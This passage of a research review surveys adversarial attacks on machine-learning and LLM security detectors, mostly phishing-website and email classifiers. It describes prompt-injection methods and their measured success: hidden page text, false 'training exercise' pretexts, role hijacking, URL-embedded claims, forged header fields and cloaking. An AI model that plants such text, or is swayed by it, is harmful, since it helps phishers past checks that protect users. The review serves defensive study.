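*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why an attack calculated on a malware detector's numerical inputs may not work with a real program. A conventional detector turns each program into a list of numbers, *x*, for example a 1 or a 0 for each permission the program might request. A researcher can often calculate a change, *δ*, that would make the detector accept *x* + *δ*. This attack in "feature space" changes only the numbers. The attacker still needs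 a real program that produces them, and there is usually no way to work backwards from the numbers to a program.

Real changes also have side effects. Adding a call to a system function means adding valid parameters for it and importing whatever it depends on, and each addition may alter other numbers in the list. The detector therefore sees

*x* + *δ* + *η*

where *η* stands for the side effects, which may help the attacker or hurt. Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on an attack in "problem space", meaning one on the object itself:

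- The attacker must have a practical way to make the change.
- The object must still do what it did before.
- It must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting all four is hard but possible. Pierazzi and colleagues took working pieces of code from harmless Android apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the new code never ran. Their dataset held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed, every malicious app that the detector had caught escaped it after the change. The attack took a few minutes per app on average, although the attacker in this test knew everything about the detector.

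Most of this difficulty disappears with text. In their comparison of earlier attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues record no side effects for the text attack, which swaps characters and words. Similarly, an email's author writes the words that an LLM will read, though a parser may change them first. The email must still persuade its victim, and a parser that drops hidden text is a clean-up step of the kind the fourth constraint describes.

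LLMs make such attacks somewhat easier with malware too, because they read text extracted from the file. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a section of text that the program never executes, so the program's behaviour stays the same. Most file formats have room for a few sentences like this, whereas reworking malicious code is harder than rewording a tweet. The need to keep the item working is therefore a much bigger obstacle to rewrite attacks than to injection.

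### Whether independent evidence exists

A bank examining a payment has its own records of the customer's past payments, but a malware analyst who receives a new file from a stranger may have only the file until somebody runs it in isolation.

Websites are somewhere in between, and Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They used four conventional classifiers, not LLMs, and 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. They scored each feature change by the effort it takes, with one unit for something a phisher can do within a day, such as changing how links look, and four units for something that takes weeks, such as building up a domain's age or traffic. For each detected phishing site, they then searched for the set of changes with the lowest total score that would get it accepted.

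The median cost of escape was two units for all four classifiers, even though they were highly accurate on unaltered sites. About 80% or more of the changes fell on three features, nearly all of them low-cost to alter. Allagan and colleagues also prove that if half of the detected sites can escape through one change at the lowest cost, the median cost of escape equals that lowest cost, however sophisticated the classifier.

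Having independent evidence was not enough, because the verdict has to depend on it. One version of the detectors relied mainly on features that are hard to fake but kept one that is easy to fake, the state of the site's security certificate, and the median cost was still two. A product that merely displays a domain's age next to a persuasive page may therefore gain little from it.

The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and they changed numbers rather than real pages, which is the shortcut that Pierazzi and colleagues warn about. The study also leaves out false explanations, which matter once an LLM reads the page. For example, a notice that the company has just moved to a new web address might lead the model to discount the fact that the domain is only three days old.

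### What the model must produce

A phishing detector gives a label, an assistant for security analysts may summarise an incident, and some code scanners propose a repair. Pandey and Bhujang tested the same kinds of planted text on labels, summaries and recommendations about what to do next, using GPT-4o-mini with no defences. Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict got 17% of malicious entries labelled benign, but it spoiled 96% of summaries and 39% of recommendations. A false claim to speak for the security team worked most often on labels (68%), followed by summaries (49%) and recommendations (34%).

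Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A label counted as a success only if it was "benign", whereas a summary counted if it left out the attack or played it down. But the scoring also reflects a real difference between the outputs, since a paragraph can mislead in many more ways than a word can.

A label offers less to check than a code repair does. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether the reply is a valid answer to the original task. It can catch a spam filter that replies with a poem, but not one that answers "non-spam" when it should have answered "spam". With a repair, a developer can compile the new code and run tests on it, though passing the tests doesn't prove that the flaw is gone.

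### How much feedback the attacker gets

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) lists five things that determine an attacker's power over a detector. One is feedback, which the paper classes as absent, limited or unlimited. It criticises research in which the attacker can make unlimited attempts unnoticed, because a real intruder usually can't even see the detector's output.

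In log analysis, an attacker usually can't see the tool's output, because it appears only on the analyst's screen. Code scanners can be quite different. If a scanner is on public sale, an attacker may be able to buy it and keep revising and rescanning the malicious code until the warning disappears.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest gives an idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. Contestants learned which steps of each attempt had worked, and they faced no penalty for failing. Even so, fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase succeeded completely. Teams that got past a text classifier had failed 89 times on average, and those that got past an LLM judge had failed 506 times, though the numbers varied very widely between teams. An attacker who gets only one try has much worse odds. An attacker who needs hundreds may be noticed, which is why David C recommends watching for failed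 attempts.

However, attackers can get feedback from a system other than the target. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attacking models on one set of agent tasks. The trained attackers also succeeded on a different benchmark against two GPT-5.6 models, where a fixed attack and an untrained attacker failed completely. If the same holds for security products, an attacker could practise on a product that gives feedback and then attack one that doesn't.

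### What the conditions predict

The table applies the five conditions to six kinds of evidence. The entries are inferences from how such products typically work, so a particular product may differ.

| Evidence | Attacker writes | Must still | Independent evidence | Model produces | Feedback | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Nearly everything on the page | Fool the visitor and collect the password | Domain age and other registry records | Label, often with reasons | Some: the attacker can see whether a browser blocks the page | Injection carries over well if the model judges the page alone, and less well if domain records can decide the verdict |
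| Email | Subject, body, links, attachments | Persuade the recipient | Past contact with the sender, domain checks | Label | Limited, unless the attacker has a mailbox behind the same product | Rewriting and false context carry over; sender history helps against strangers but not against a hijacked account |
| Fraud | Little in payment data, most of a scam message | Move the money | The bank's own records | Score or decision | Clear but costly: the payment goes through or it doesn't | Weak carry-over for payments, stronger for scam messages |
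| Malware | The whole file | Run | Behaviour when run in isolation | Label and explanation | Often good, through public scanning services | Rewriting is difficult, but added false context works unless the product also runs the file |
| Logs | A few fields | Carry out the intrusion | Fields the server records, other logs | Label, summary or advice | Little or none | Short injections carry over, with effects that depend on the output |
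| Code | The submitted code, its comments and names | Compile and keep the flaw | Tests, attempts to exploit the flaw | Findings and repairs | Good if the attacker can run the same scanner | False comments hide flaws from a model that only reads, and less often from one that tests its findings |

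## Can a phishing website mislead the model that inspects it?

A phishing website typically imitates a company's sign-in page and sends whatever the visitor types to the attacker. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave six models the address, the HTML source and a screenshot of each of 19,131 real phishing sites from 2024. GPT-4.1 recognised 93.9% of the sites and Gemini 2.0 Flash 90.5%. Phishpedia, an older detector that matches logos against a list of known brands, caught no more than 43%. On 243 legitimate sites, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 2.9% and gave no definite verdict on another 22%.

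These are good results for models not trained for the task. But Ji and Kim added no attacks of their own, and a phisher who expects an LLM to read the page can include text meant to mislead the model.

### What the model reads and the visitor doesn't

A browser turns a page's source into a picture, and much of the source never appears in that picture. Koide and colleagues call this gap "perceptual asymmetry". The attacker needs the page to keep working and the visitor to notice nothing odd, and they list six places that allow both:

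- **Metadata**, such as the page's title and its description for search engines. A browser tab shows only the start of a long title, so an attacker can add a run of blank characters and continue writing out of sight.
- **Scripts and comments**, meaning program code and programmers' notes, which the browser doesn't display.
- **Invisible content**, which the page's styling hides or places outside the window.
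- **Visible content** that people overlook, such as tiny text, text in almost the same colour as the background, or a footer.
- **Embedded resources**, such as an image with words drawn in it.
- **The address**, parts of which the attacker can fill with any words.

An attacker can also use a comment or script to imitate the markup that ends a document, then add more text after it. The browser applies strict rules and ignores the imitation. An LLM tolerates small errors in code better, so it may treat the page as finished and the text that follows as coming from someone else.

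How much of an attacker's text reaches the model depends on the product. Ji and Kim, for instance, stripped out scripts and styling to shorten the HTML, which would also remove anything an attacker had written inside a script. But a product can't discard the title and body text, because they are part of what it has to judge.

### Two thousand altered pages

Koide and colleagues published their study in February 2026 and later revised it. They built imitation sign-in pages for ten well-known brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and wrote 25 messages to plant in them, using five techniques.

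| Technique | Messages | What the planted text does |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate pretexting | 5 | Claims that the page exists for training, research or development |
| Role hijacking | 8 | Tells the model to judge as somebody less careful or less competent would |
| Safety policy triggering | 4 | Tries to provoke a refusal or set off a content filter |
| Tool/function hijacking | 5 | Asks for a different format, different field names or another language |
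| Content flooding | 3 | Demands so much work that the reply is late or never finishes |

Each message went into eight positions, covering every place on the list except the address. Ten brands, 25 messages and eight positions make 2,000 pages. The four models were GPT-5 (the August version), Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, all from 2025.

The set-up favoured the detector because the models probably knew these brands' real domains, and each test page had a domain of 8 to 12 random letters, which no real bank or shop would use. Without the planted text, every model flagged every page in all five runs.

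The table gives the attack success rate for the 2,000 pages and for two smaller tests, discussed below. Refusals and broken output again count as successful attacks. The plain prompt asked only whether the site was phishing. The detailed prompt, adapted from an earlier detector, also explained how to examine the domain, the page's appearance and its source.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
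|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 built pages | Plain | 39.9% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 84.7% |
| 2,000 built pages | Detailed | 10.1% | 76.2% | 55.4% | 75.6% |
| Address only (200) | Plain | 20.0% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Address only (200) | Detailed | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Real sites (225 altered pages) | Plain | 52.0% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 77.8% |
| Real sites (225 altered pages) | Detailed | 20.9% | 43.6% | 45.3% | 62.2% |

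Better instructions cut GPT-5's failures on the built pages by three quarters. They helped Gemma and Llama only a little, and Grok did worse with them. Koide and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may confuse some models. A product maker can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

The choice of brand made little difference. For a given model and prompt, success rates typically differed by 11 to 17 percentage points across the ten brands, and Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 to 0.15. All ten brands are famous, so this finding may not apply to a page that imitates a small local bank.

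The rates count both wrong verdicts and missing ones. A missing verdict helps the phisher only if the product lets a page through without one. Twelve of the 25 messages were availability attacks (the last three techniques in the list). Sometimes the model's written rationale still mentioned signs of phishing, but the field that software reads was unusable.

### Why a false explanation worked best

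Legitimate pretexting, the false-context attack in this set, was consistently the strongest technique. Under the plain prompt, it succeeded against GPT-5 on 58.3% of the pages that used it and against Grok 4 Fast on 97.3%. Five of the 25 messages were of this type, and the other 20 had a calculated success rate of about 35% against GPT-5 and 57% against Grok.

A note claiming that a page was built for a phishing exercise is hard for a model to dismiss because it fits the evidence. Companies and universities do run such exercises, and a page built for one would have a copied logo, a sign-in form and an unfamiliar domain. If the note were true, it would account for everything suspicious on the page, and "not phishing" would be a defensible answer. Nothing on the page can confirm or refute the note.

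Developers train models to be wary of text that tells them to ignore their instructions, and a filter can search for such phrases. But a sentence about a university course contains no such order and looks like ordinary page content.

This may be why earlier tests were more reassuring. *KnowPhish* (2024) describes a detector that uses an LLM to identify the brand a page imitates. It tested the detector on 200 phishing pages with an instruction planted in the HTML to answer that the brand was not identifiable, and reports that the detector was fairly robust. *PhishAgent* (2024) reports a similar result for another detector, tested on 500 phishing samples with hostile prompts planted in the HTML, the screenshots or both. The *KnowPhish* attack was an instruction override, and a detector can resist that without having any protection against a plausible lie.

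### Hidden text, visible text and better eyesight

Text in the metadata, scripts, comments and invisible elements generally succeeded more often than text that the page displayed. A model receives the hidden text as exact characters, whereas it has to make out faint or tiny words in a screenshot. The title and description are also meant to summarise the page, so a model may use them to interpret the rest. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because each model received the source together with the screenshot, and words that a page displays usually leave some trace in its source too.

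Models with weaker vision were harder to fool with displayed text, apparently because they couldn't read it. Better vision that helps a detector recognise a copied logo may also let it read pale grey text that no visitor would notice.

Several published detectors split the work into steps, such as deciding whether a page asks for a password and identifying the brand it imitates. In a smaller experiment, Koide and colleagues tested these two steps using only screenshots. They placed each of four messages in near-invisible text on pages for the ten brands, giving 40 samples. Two of the messages were claims about security training, one was a role hijack and one was an instruction about language.

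When asked to name the brand, GPT-5 failed on five of the 40 pages, Grok on two, and Llama and Gemma on one each, as one would expect if sharper vision increases exposure. In some cases the model named a fictitious organisation that appeared only in the planted text. On the password question, Llama failed on ten pages, GPT-5 on eight, Grok on three and Gemma on one, so differences in vision can't fully explain the failures. With only 40 pages, different results on a few of them would change the ranking.

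Errors like these can affect a detector's later steps. If the detector gets the brand wrong, it compares the site's address with the wrong company's domains. If it decides that the page doesn't ask for a password, it may never make the comparison.

Ji and Kim recommend screenshots as the main input for identifying brands, partly because text in the HTML and the address can mislead the model. Using screenshots would also keep hidden text from the model. The 40 pages show that this wouldn't remove the problem, although the failure rates, from 2.5% to 25%, were lower than most in the main experiment. The tasks and messages also differed, so the missing HTML may not explain the lower rates.

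### Words in the address

An attacker must register a domain, the part of an address with a name and an ending such as ".com". The attacker can then write almost anything before the domain (the subdomain) or after it (the path, query and fragment), including a claim that the site belongs to a security course.

Koide and colleagues left the pages unchanged and put five messages into each of these four parts, for ten brands. Under the plain prompt, these short messages fooled three of the four models, including Grok in a third of cases. The detailed prompt nearly eliminated the failures for GPT-5 and Grok, but Llama still failed on 16% of the addresses. Gemma never failed, which is odd because it was the smallest model in the study and did badly on planted HTML.

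*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher attack success rates, from 32.9% to 99.9% across twelve models, most of them older, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models acted as web agents deciding whether to accept a link in situations such as tracking a parcel or looking for a job. The links led to known malicious domains, with reassuring words around them. In a small demonstration with Llama-3-8B, two attacks that disguised the address succeeded 60% and 75% of the time, compared with 15% and 20% for two that didn't.

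Kong and colleagues' results differ from Koide and colleagues' partly because a model that sees only a link has no copied sign-in page to make it suspicious. Kong and colleagues also used software to improve disguises that had fooled a model less than 10% of the time, so their figures describe attacks after some refinement. Their highest figures are weaker evidence that the disguises work than they seem, because a model that accepts nearly every link would be fooled close to 100% of the time however the attacker worded the link.

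### The same attack on real sites

Pages built from templates are tidier than real ones, so Koide and colleagues also used 25 phishing sites that the scanning service urlscan.io had labelled malicious on a single day. All four models flagged every site before it was altered. The researchers then planted text in each site, using three techniques (pretexting, role hijacking and flooding) in each of three places. This gave nine versions of each site, or 225 pages.

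The attacks still succeeded 52.0% to 77.8% of the time with the plain prompt. GPT-5 failed more often here than on the built pages, but this test left out two of the five techniques, so the difference doesn't show that real sites are easier to disguise. The detailed prompt helped every model this time, including Grok. The 225 pages are based on only 25 sites, so these percentages are less certain than the page count might suggest.

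### Changing the page itself

A phisher could also change how the page looks or how its code works, without targeting the model directly. *From ML to LLM* (Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a tool named PhishOracle. The tool takes a legitimate page and applies changes chosen at random from 12 that affect its content, such as adding a pop-up sign-in form or dummy tags, and five that affect its appearance, such as fading, rotating or watermarking the logo. It also generates a lookalike address.

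The LLM detector in the test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. It first named the brand and then judged whether the address belonged to it. Kulkarni and colleagues ran one version on screenshots and another on HTML, and compared both with three conventional detectors.

| Detector | Input | Recall on ordinary phishing | Recall on PhishOracle pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Screenshot | 97.25% | 79.51% |
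| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HTML | 73.83% | 67.55% |
| Phishpedia | Screenshot | 81.63% | 40% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 88.35% | 72.89% |
| Stack model | Address and HTML | 98.32% | 70.86% |

Gemini handled altered logos much better than Phishpedia did, presumably because it could also read the brand's name elsewhere on the page. Its recall on HTML was poor from the start and fell by six points, but its precision rose, so its F1 score barely changed, going from 75.09% to 75.34%.

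The two columns cover different pages, not the same pages before and after an attack, so these drops are not attack success rates in the sense used above. The ordinary phishing pages came from the web, while PhishOracle generated the others from legitimate pages. The screenshot test also used only 170 generated pages.

With that caution, planted text did more harm than rewriting on the websites, as it did with the Twitter bots. PhishOracle's changes lowered a 2024 model's recall by at most 18 points, while a few planted sentences made newer models fail on 40% to 85% of pages they had otherwise classified perfectly. However, PhishOracle's changes were random and not designed to mislead LLMs in particular, so a careful rewrite might mislead models more often.

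A rewritten phishing page must also still fool people and collect their passwords. In Kulkarni and colleagues' user study, people took about 48% of the generated pages for legitimate ones. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had 14 LLMs write phishing pages from scratch and then tested them. Only 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly could take a password and store it. The others failed mostly because their server-side code didn't save anything. GPT-4.1's success rate was between 86.3% and 94.1%, so this is less of a problem for an attacker with a strong model. Real phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals share, worked in 57.8% of cases in the same test. Adding a comment or a longer title to a site that already works carries almost no risk of breaking it.

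### The one thing on the page that is hard to fake

A phisher can copy everything on a company's sign-in page, but can't put the copy on the company's domain without breaking into its systems. This gives website detection an advantage over bot detection, because a mismatch between the brand and the domain is strong evidence and doesn't depend on any claim on the page.

Every page in the main experiment had such a mismatch, and the models were given the address. The planted text still changed the verdict because the prompt let the model decide how much the domain mattered. In one of PhishOracle's successes, Gemini correctly identified Yahoo as the brand on an imitation page, but then accepted a "signup-yahoo" domain as Yahoo's own.

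Ordinary software wouldn't make that mistake if it compared the domain with a list of Yahoo's real ones. InjectDefuser, the defence proposed by Koide and colleagues, includes giving the model such a list. But the software would still need to know which brand to look up, and planted text can also cause the wrong brand to be identified. A list also does little against a scam shop that doesn't imitate any brand.

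### A different page for the scanner

So far the visitor and the detector have received the same page, but phishers have long used cloaking, which means showing the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to everyone else. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes three ways to tell visitors apart: the program name sent with the request, the network address, and whether the visiting program runs the page's JavaScript, which some automated scanners don't.

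*PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an analysis of 2,933 phishing kits, of which 2,831 (96.5%) contained some form of cloaking. The paper's system tries to get past cloaking by looking like the intended victim. It finds records of similar sites, and an LLM proposes a browser identity, a country and a type of network, such as a home or mobile connection. In a 21-day trial on 32,487 suspicious addresses, the system generated 91 such profiles and improved the detection of phishing sites by up to 33.8% over a standard scanner in a US cloud. The LLM that chooses the profile reads the suspicious address and records of how earlier phishing sites behaved, so attackers write part of its input too.

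An attacker can combine cloaking with prompt injection. If the server recognises the scanner, it can send the planted text only to the scanner, so the attacker doesn't have to hide it from visitors. But it would be simpler to send the scanner a harmless page with no injection. Injection is therefore most useful where cloaking fails, for example against a detector inside the victim's browser, like Chrome's, which reads the same page the victim is looking at.

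A product could visit each site twice, once as a scanner and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results, but many legitimate sites also treat some visitors differently. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched the 10,000 most popular sites with an ordinary browser identity and with the name of OpenAI's page fetcher, keeping everything else the same. Requests under the fetcher's name received the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Text written only for AI readers was rare. Pages also change between visits as adverts and headlines rotate, and these changes alone caused a simple comparison to flag 7.2% of sites. By repeating visits with the ordinary browser identity, the researchers measured this variation and brought false alarms below 1%. Even then, a difference between the two visits does not show that a site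 is malicious.

### Newer models

By late 2026, the four models in Koide and colleagues' study were more than a year behind the leading ones. The closest test of newer models is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in October. *BrowseSafe++* tests whether models can identify which web pages contain an injection, using 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except for an injection in one of them.

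On HTML, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the general-purpose models, 91.6%, but wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.0% but had a lower F1 score, 86.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer on 25% to 30% of pages, depending on the format. Counting its refusals as warnings raised its false positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%. A website scanner built on that model would have to decide how to treat the many pages without a verdict, even if no attacker had tried to cause refusals.

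Some models recognised injections when asked to look for them but followed the same injections while carrying out a task for a user. Attacks that worked on only a few percent of tasks in their fixed form reached success rates of up to 95.4% after software revised them using the target agent's responses. However, these were browser agents working for a user, and none of them was judging whether a site was phishing.

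The benchmark also leaves out the technique that worked best in Koide and colleagues' study, a note describing the page as a university exercise. It includes only pages whose planted text instructs an agent to depart from its task, and the note gives no instruction. A model with a perfect score on *BrowseSafe++* could therefore still be misled by such a note.

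## How do LLM email classifiers fail under test?

Many victims reach a phishing page through an email, so an email security product can stop the attack before anyone opens the page. But the email often contains less evidence of phishing than the page. The page may have a copied sign-in form, which is strong evidence, while the email may only be a polite request to look at a document.

### What is particular to email

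Email headers record the sender's address and the results of checks such as DMARC. An attacker who owns a lookalike domain can pass those checks, as in the payroll example.

Email replies usually include the earlier messages as ordinary text, so an attacker can invent a conversation and "reply" to it. Only the company's own mail records would show that the conversation never took place.

Email formatting can also hide text from the recipient. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) reports invisible, legitimate-looking text in 15.3% of sampled phishing emails and deliberately malformed HTML in 28.8%. One answer, which *VBSF* (2025) explores for spam, is to classify a rendered image of the email, which contains only what the recipient would see.

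Besides the sender's history, other evidence outside the message can help identify phishing. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, has a 19-step phishing procedure that includes checking links against lists of known threats and searching for foreign sign-ins soon after the email arrived. Most of the experiments below gave the model only the email's text, without attachments, so they test a product with little evidence to check the attacker's words against.

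Nearly all the email a company receives is legitimate, so a product that wrongly blocks even a few percent of it will block a lot of mail that people need.

### Rewriting and injection in 2025

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, by Hasan and colleagues (December 2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 with a framework called LLM-PEA. The emails came from a public dataset on Kaggle.

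| Test | Emails | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 2,000 (half phishing) | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| Missed after rewriting | 189 | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Missed with one override added | 1,000 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Missed after rewriting, with one of six injections added | 1,134 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The rewriting test started with 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught. GPT-4o reworded them in professional business language with better grammar but kept every request from the originals. Discarding refusals and corrupted texts left 189 emails.

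Hasan and colleagues ran the override test on 1,000 phishing emails without first checking which ones the models could catch. They count every miss as a successful attack but don't report how many of these emails each model missed without the override. Grok-3 misclassified about 240 of the 2,000 emails in the clean test. If half of those were phishing, its 12.3% attack success rate could consist almost entirely of emails it would have missed anyway.

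The most surprising results are in the last row, which covers the 189 rewritten emails with six different injections added one at a time, making 1,134 versions. Claude had missed 24 of the emails after rewriting alone, so it should have missed 144 versions if the injections had no effect. It missed 33. GPT-4o missed 13, compared with an expected 48. The injected text seems to have worked as a warning sign for these two models. Only Grok-3 did worse, going from no misses to 18.

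The attack success rates of 10% to 40% in the paper's conclusion don't match its tables. Only two of the nine rates above reach 10%, and none reaches 13%.

### Why the rates are so much lower than for bots

Orenstein and Birman planted an override among bots' tweets, which got nearly all the bots past Gemma-7B and most past Llama-3-8B. The most obvious difference from Hasan and colleagues' study is that Orenstein and Birman used small open models from 2024, while Hasan and colleagues used large commercial models whose developers had trained them to resist such instructions.

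The choice of emails also kept the rewriting figures low. The test used only emails that all three models recognised as phishing, which were probably blatant. It excluded emails that only one or two models caught, and a little rewording might have let those evade detection.

A phishing email also has to ask for something, such as a password or a payment. The prompt for the clean test listed five signs of phishing, including poor grammar or style and an unprofessional structure. Rewriting removes those two, but the request has to stay. A bot's tweet often needs no such request, so an attacker can change more of the features that reveal it as a bot's.

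The email models had only the attacker's text, so the share of the evidence that the attacker wrote doesn't explain the gap. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor contributed.

Some of the email figures may be mostly noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (*Same Attack, Different Judge*, 2026) sent identical emails to newer models several times and found that the verdicts changed 1.5% to 5.2% of the time. Hasan and colleagues report no such check, although Claude missed one of the 189 original emails when given them again.

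### Harder emails and newer models

In tests published in October 2026, Li and colleagues apparently used the same Kaggle collection. Out of 100 phishing emails, GPT-6 Astra caught 64, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61, and three Chinese GLM models caught between 77 and 81. None wrongly flagged more than 1% of legitimate emails. The models may have missed so many phishing emails because they were only asked whether each email was phishing or legitimate, without a list of signs to look for.

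A false-context attack added forged data fields to make it look as if earlier security checks had found the email safe. GPT-6 Astra then let through 33% of the emails it had previously caught, and GPT-5.6 Sol let through 28%, but the GLM models let through only 8% to 11%. The forged fields were beside the email's text, where a real sender usually can't write, so a product that keeps its own fields separate from the message should be less exposed.

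A simpler attack, which needed no forged fields, used one sentence describing the email as a training example. It got between 0% and 28% of the caught emails past the classifier, depending on the LLM. The sentence closely resembles the false explanation that worked best on websites. None of Hasan and colleagues' six injections was quite like it, because each named the verdict the attacker wanted. Their low rates are therefore weak evidence that LLMs resist false context.

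Rewriting can also change much more than an email's grammar. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested LLM agents that manage a user's inbox. Six current agents caught every phishing email in a sample from old public collections. The researchers then used software to improve instructions for writing phishing emails, based on how each agent responded, and combined the lessons into one general set. Of nine other agents tested on emails written from the general set, four caught fewer than 10%.

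An agent caught an email only if it reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. Replying with a question counted as a miss, which makes the test stricter than asking the agent to label phishing emails. The four agents complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests by clicking a link, giving out information or drafting an unsafe reply.

The most effective phishing emails posed as the next step in an existing project. In one example, a supposed colleague thanks the recipient for some test results, refers to Thursday's meeting and asks for an access token to finish the job. When Tan and colleagues replaced this framing with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100%. Judging by the percentages, each batch had only about a dozen phishing emails, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction makes sense, though, because urgency is one of the best-known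 signs of phishing, while a request that continues a project looks like ordinary office mail.

Unlike the vulnerable agents, Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email written from the six sets of instructions the software had tuned, including those from the set tuned against Sonnet itself.

Results can also depend a lot on how a researcher generates the emails. In *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?*, Zhou (2025) had an LLM write scams aimed at academics. GPT-5 missed 15.6% of a carefully filtered set and 71.5% of a rougher one. GPT-4o, which scored 95% in Hasan and colleagues' test, missed 99.8% of the rougher set. Zhou concludes that models detect more polished attacks more easily, but they may have missed some of the rougher emails because those emails barely looked like scams. The sets also contained no legitimate mail, so a model could have scored 100% by flagging everything.

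### What happens in other languages

Hasan and colleagues also translated 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The table shows the share of legitimate emails that each model wrongly flagged.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Bangla | 12.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% |
| Chinese | 14.1% | 17.1% | 44.7% |
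| Hindi | 14.1% | 24.7% | 41.2% |

Claude was the most accurate model in English, where it wrongly flagged four legitimate emails, but it wrongly flagged 52 in Bangla. Its false positive rate averaged 24.1% across the three translations, ten times its rate in English.

These results don't show that translation helps a phisher, although the paper describes it as an attack. Every model caught eight or nine of the nine phishing emails in every language. With only nine emails, each one changes recall by 11 percentage points, so the test couldn't have detected a modest loss. The results do show harm to people who write legitimate email in these languages.

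The false positive rates are more reliable because they rest on 170 emails per language. But the Bangla emails were translated from English rather than written by Bangla speakers, and awkward phrasing from the translation may have looked like the poor style that the researchers' prompt lists as a sign of phishing.

The language of the defender's question seems to matter less. Zhou kept the scam emails in English and asked about them in either English or Chinese. On the rough set, switching the question from English to Chinese lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 99.0% to 97.3% and GPT-5's from 28.5% to 24.6%. The drop was larger, between 6.5 and 10.4 points, when the scam was an image.

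### One model, ten sets of instructions

In the tests described so far, the attacker changed the email while the defender's instructions stayed the same. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) instead varies the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before it sees any email. Its benchmark, PhishNChips, tests ten system prompts on 11 models, with 2,000 emails per combination, for a total of 220,000 evaluations.

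Half the emails were phishing. Their links came from public lists of real phishing sites, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text around them. The model being tested had to decide whether to proceed with the link or block it.

GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, missed under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first. It missed 97% when the instructions described it as an assistant to a busy executive who valued efficiency. Nobody had attacked the model, and a company could easily write the second set of instructions for an assistant that handles email.

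Averaged over all 11 models, the security-first prompt missed only 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of legitimate email, so telling a model to be cautious is not enough by itself.

Litvak then made the prompt more specific, telling the model to rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matches the link's domain. The two rarely match in ordinary phishing, because the sender uses a free email account or a throwaway address and the link leads somewhere else. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall at a false positive rate of 3.8%.

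Some models lost recall under the same narrow instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from an average of 94.6% under six general prompts to 75.4%, while the share of legitimate email it blocked fell from 81.2% to about 3%. Much of its earlier recall came from blocking most email, legitimate or not. Litvak instead calls the drop in recall a paradox, in which a narrow instruction crowds out a model's broader judgment.

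### When the domains match

An attacker can defeat the comparison between the sender's domain and the link's domain by registering one domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both. Litvak's test set included 73 phishing emails with matching domains. The table gives recall averaged over the 11 models.

| Instructions | Other phishing | Matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 54.9% | 81.2% |
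| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Compare the domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Compare the domains and distrust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Compare the domains and block if in any doubt | 98.6% | 87.9% |

Recall fell by half with the fourth prompt. Some individual models lost far more with the third. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98.7% to 30.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 65.4% to 6.8%, while Qwen 3 barely changed. The test used only 73 emails, so each model's figure could be off by 10 to 12 points, but that is too little to explain drops this large.

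The instruction to trust a match caused the failure. With minimal instructions, the models caught more of these emails than of the other phishing emails, so these weren't unusually hard to recognise.

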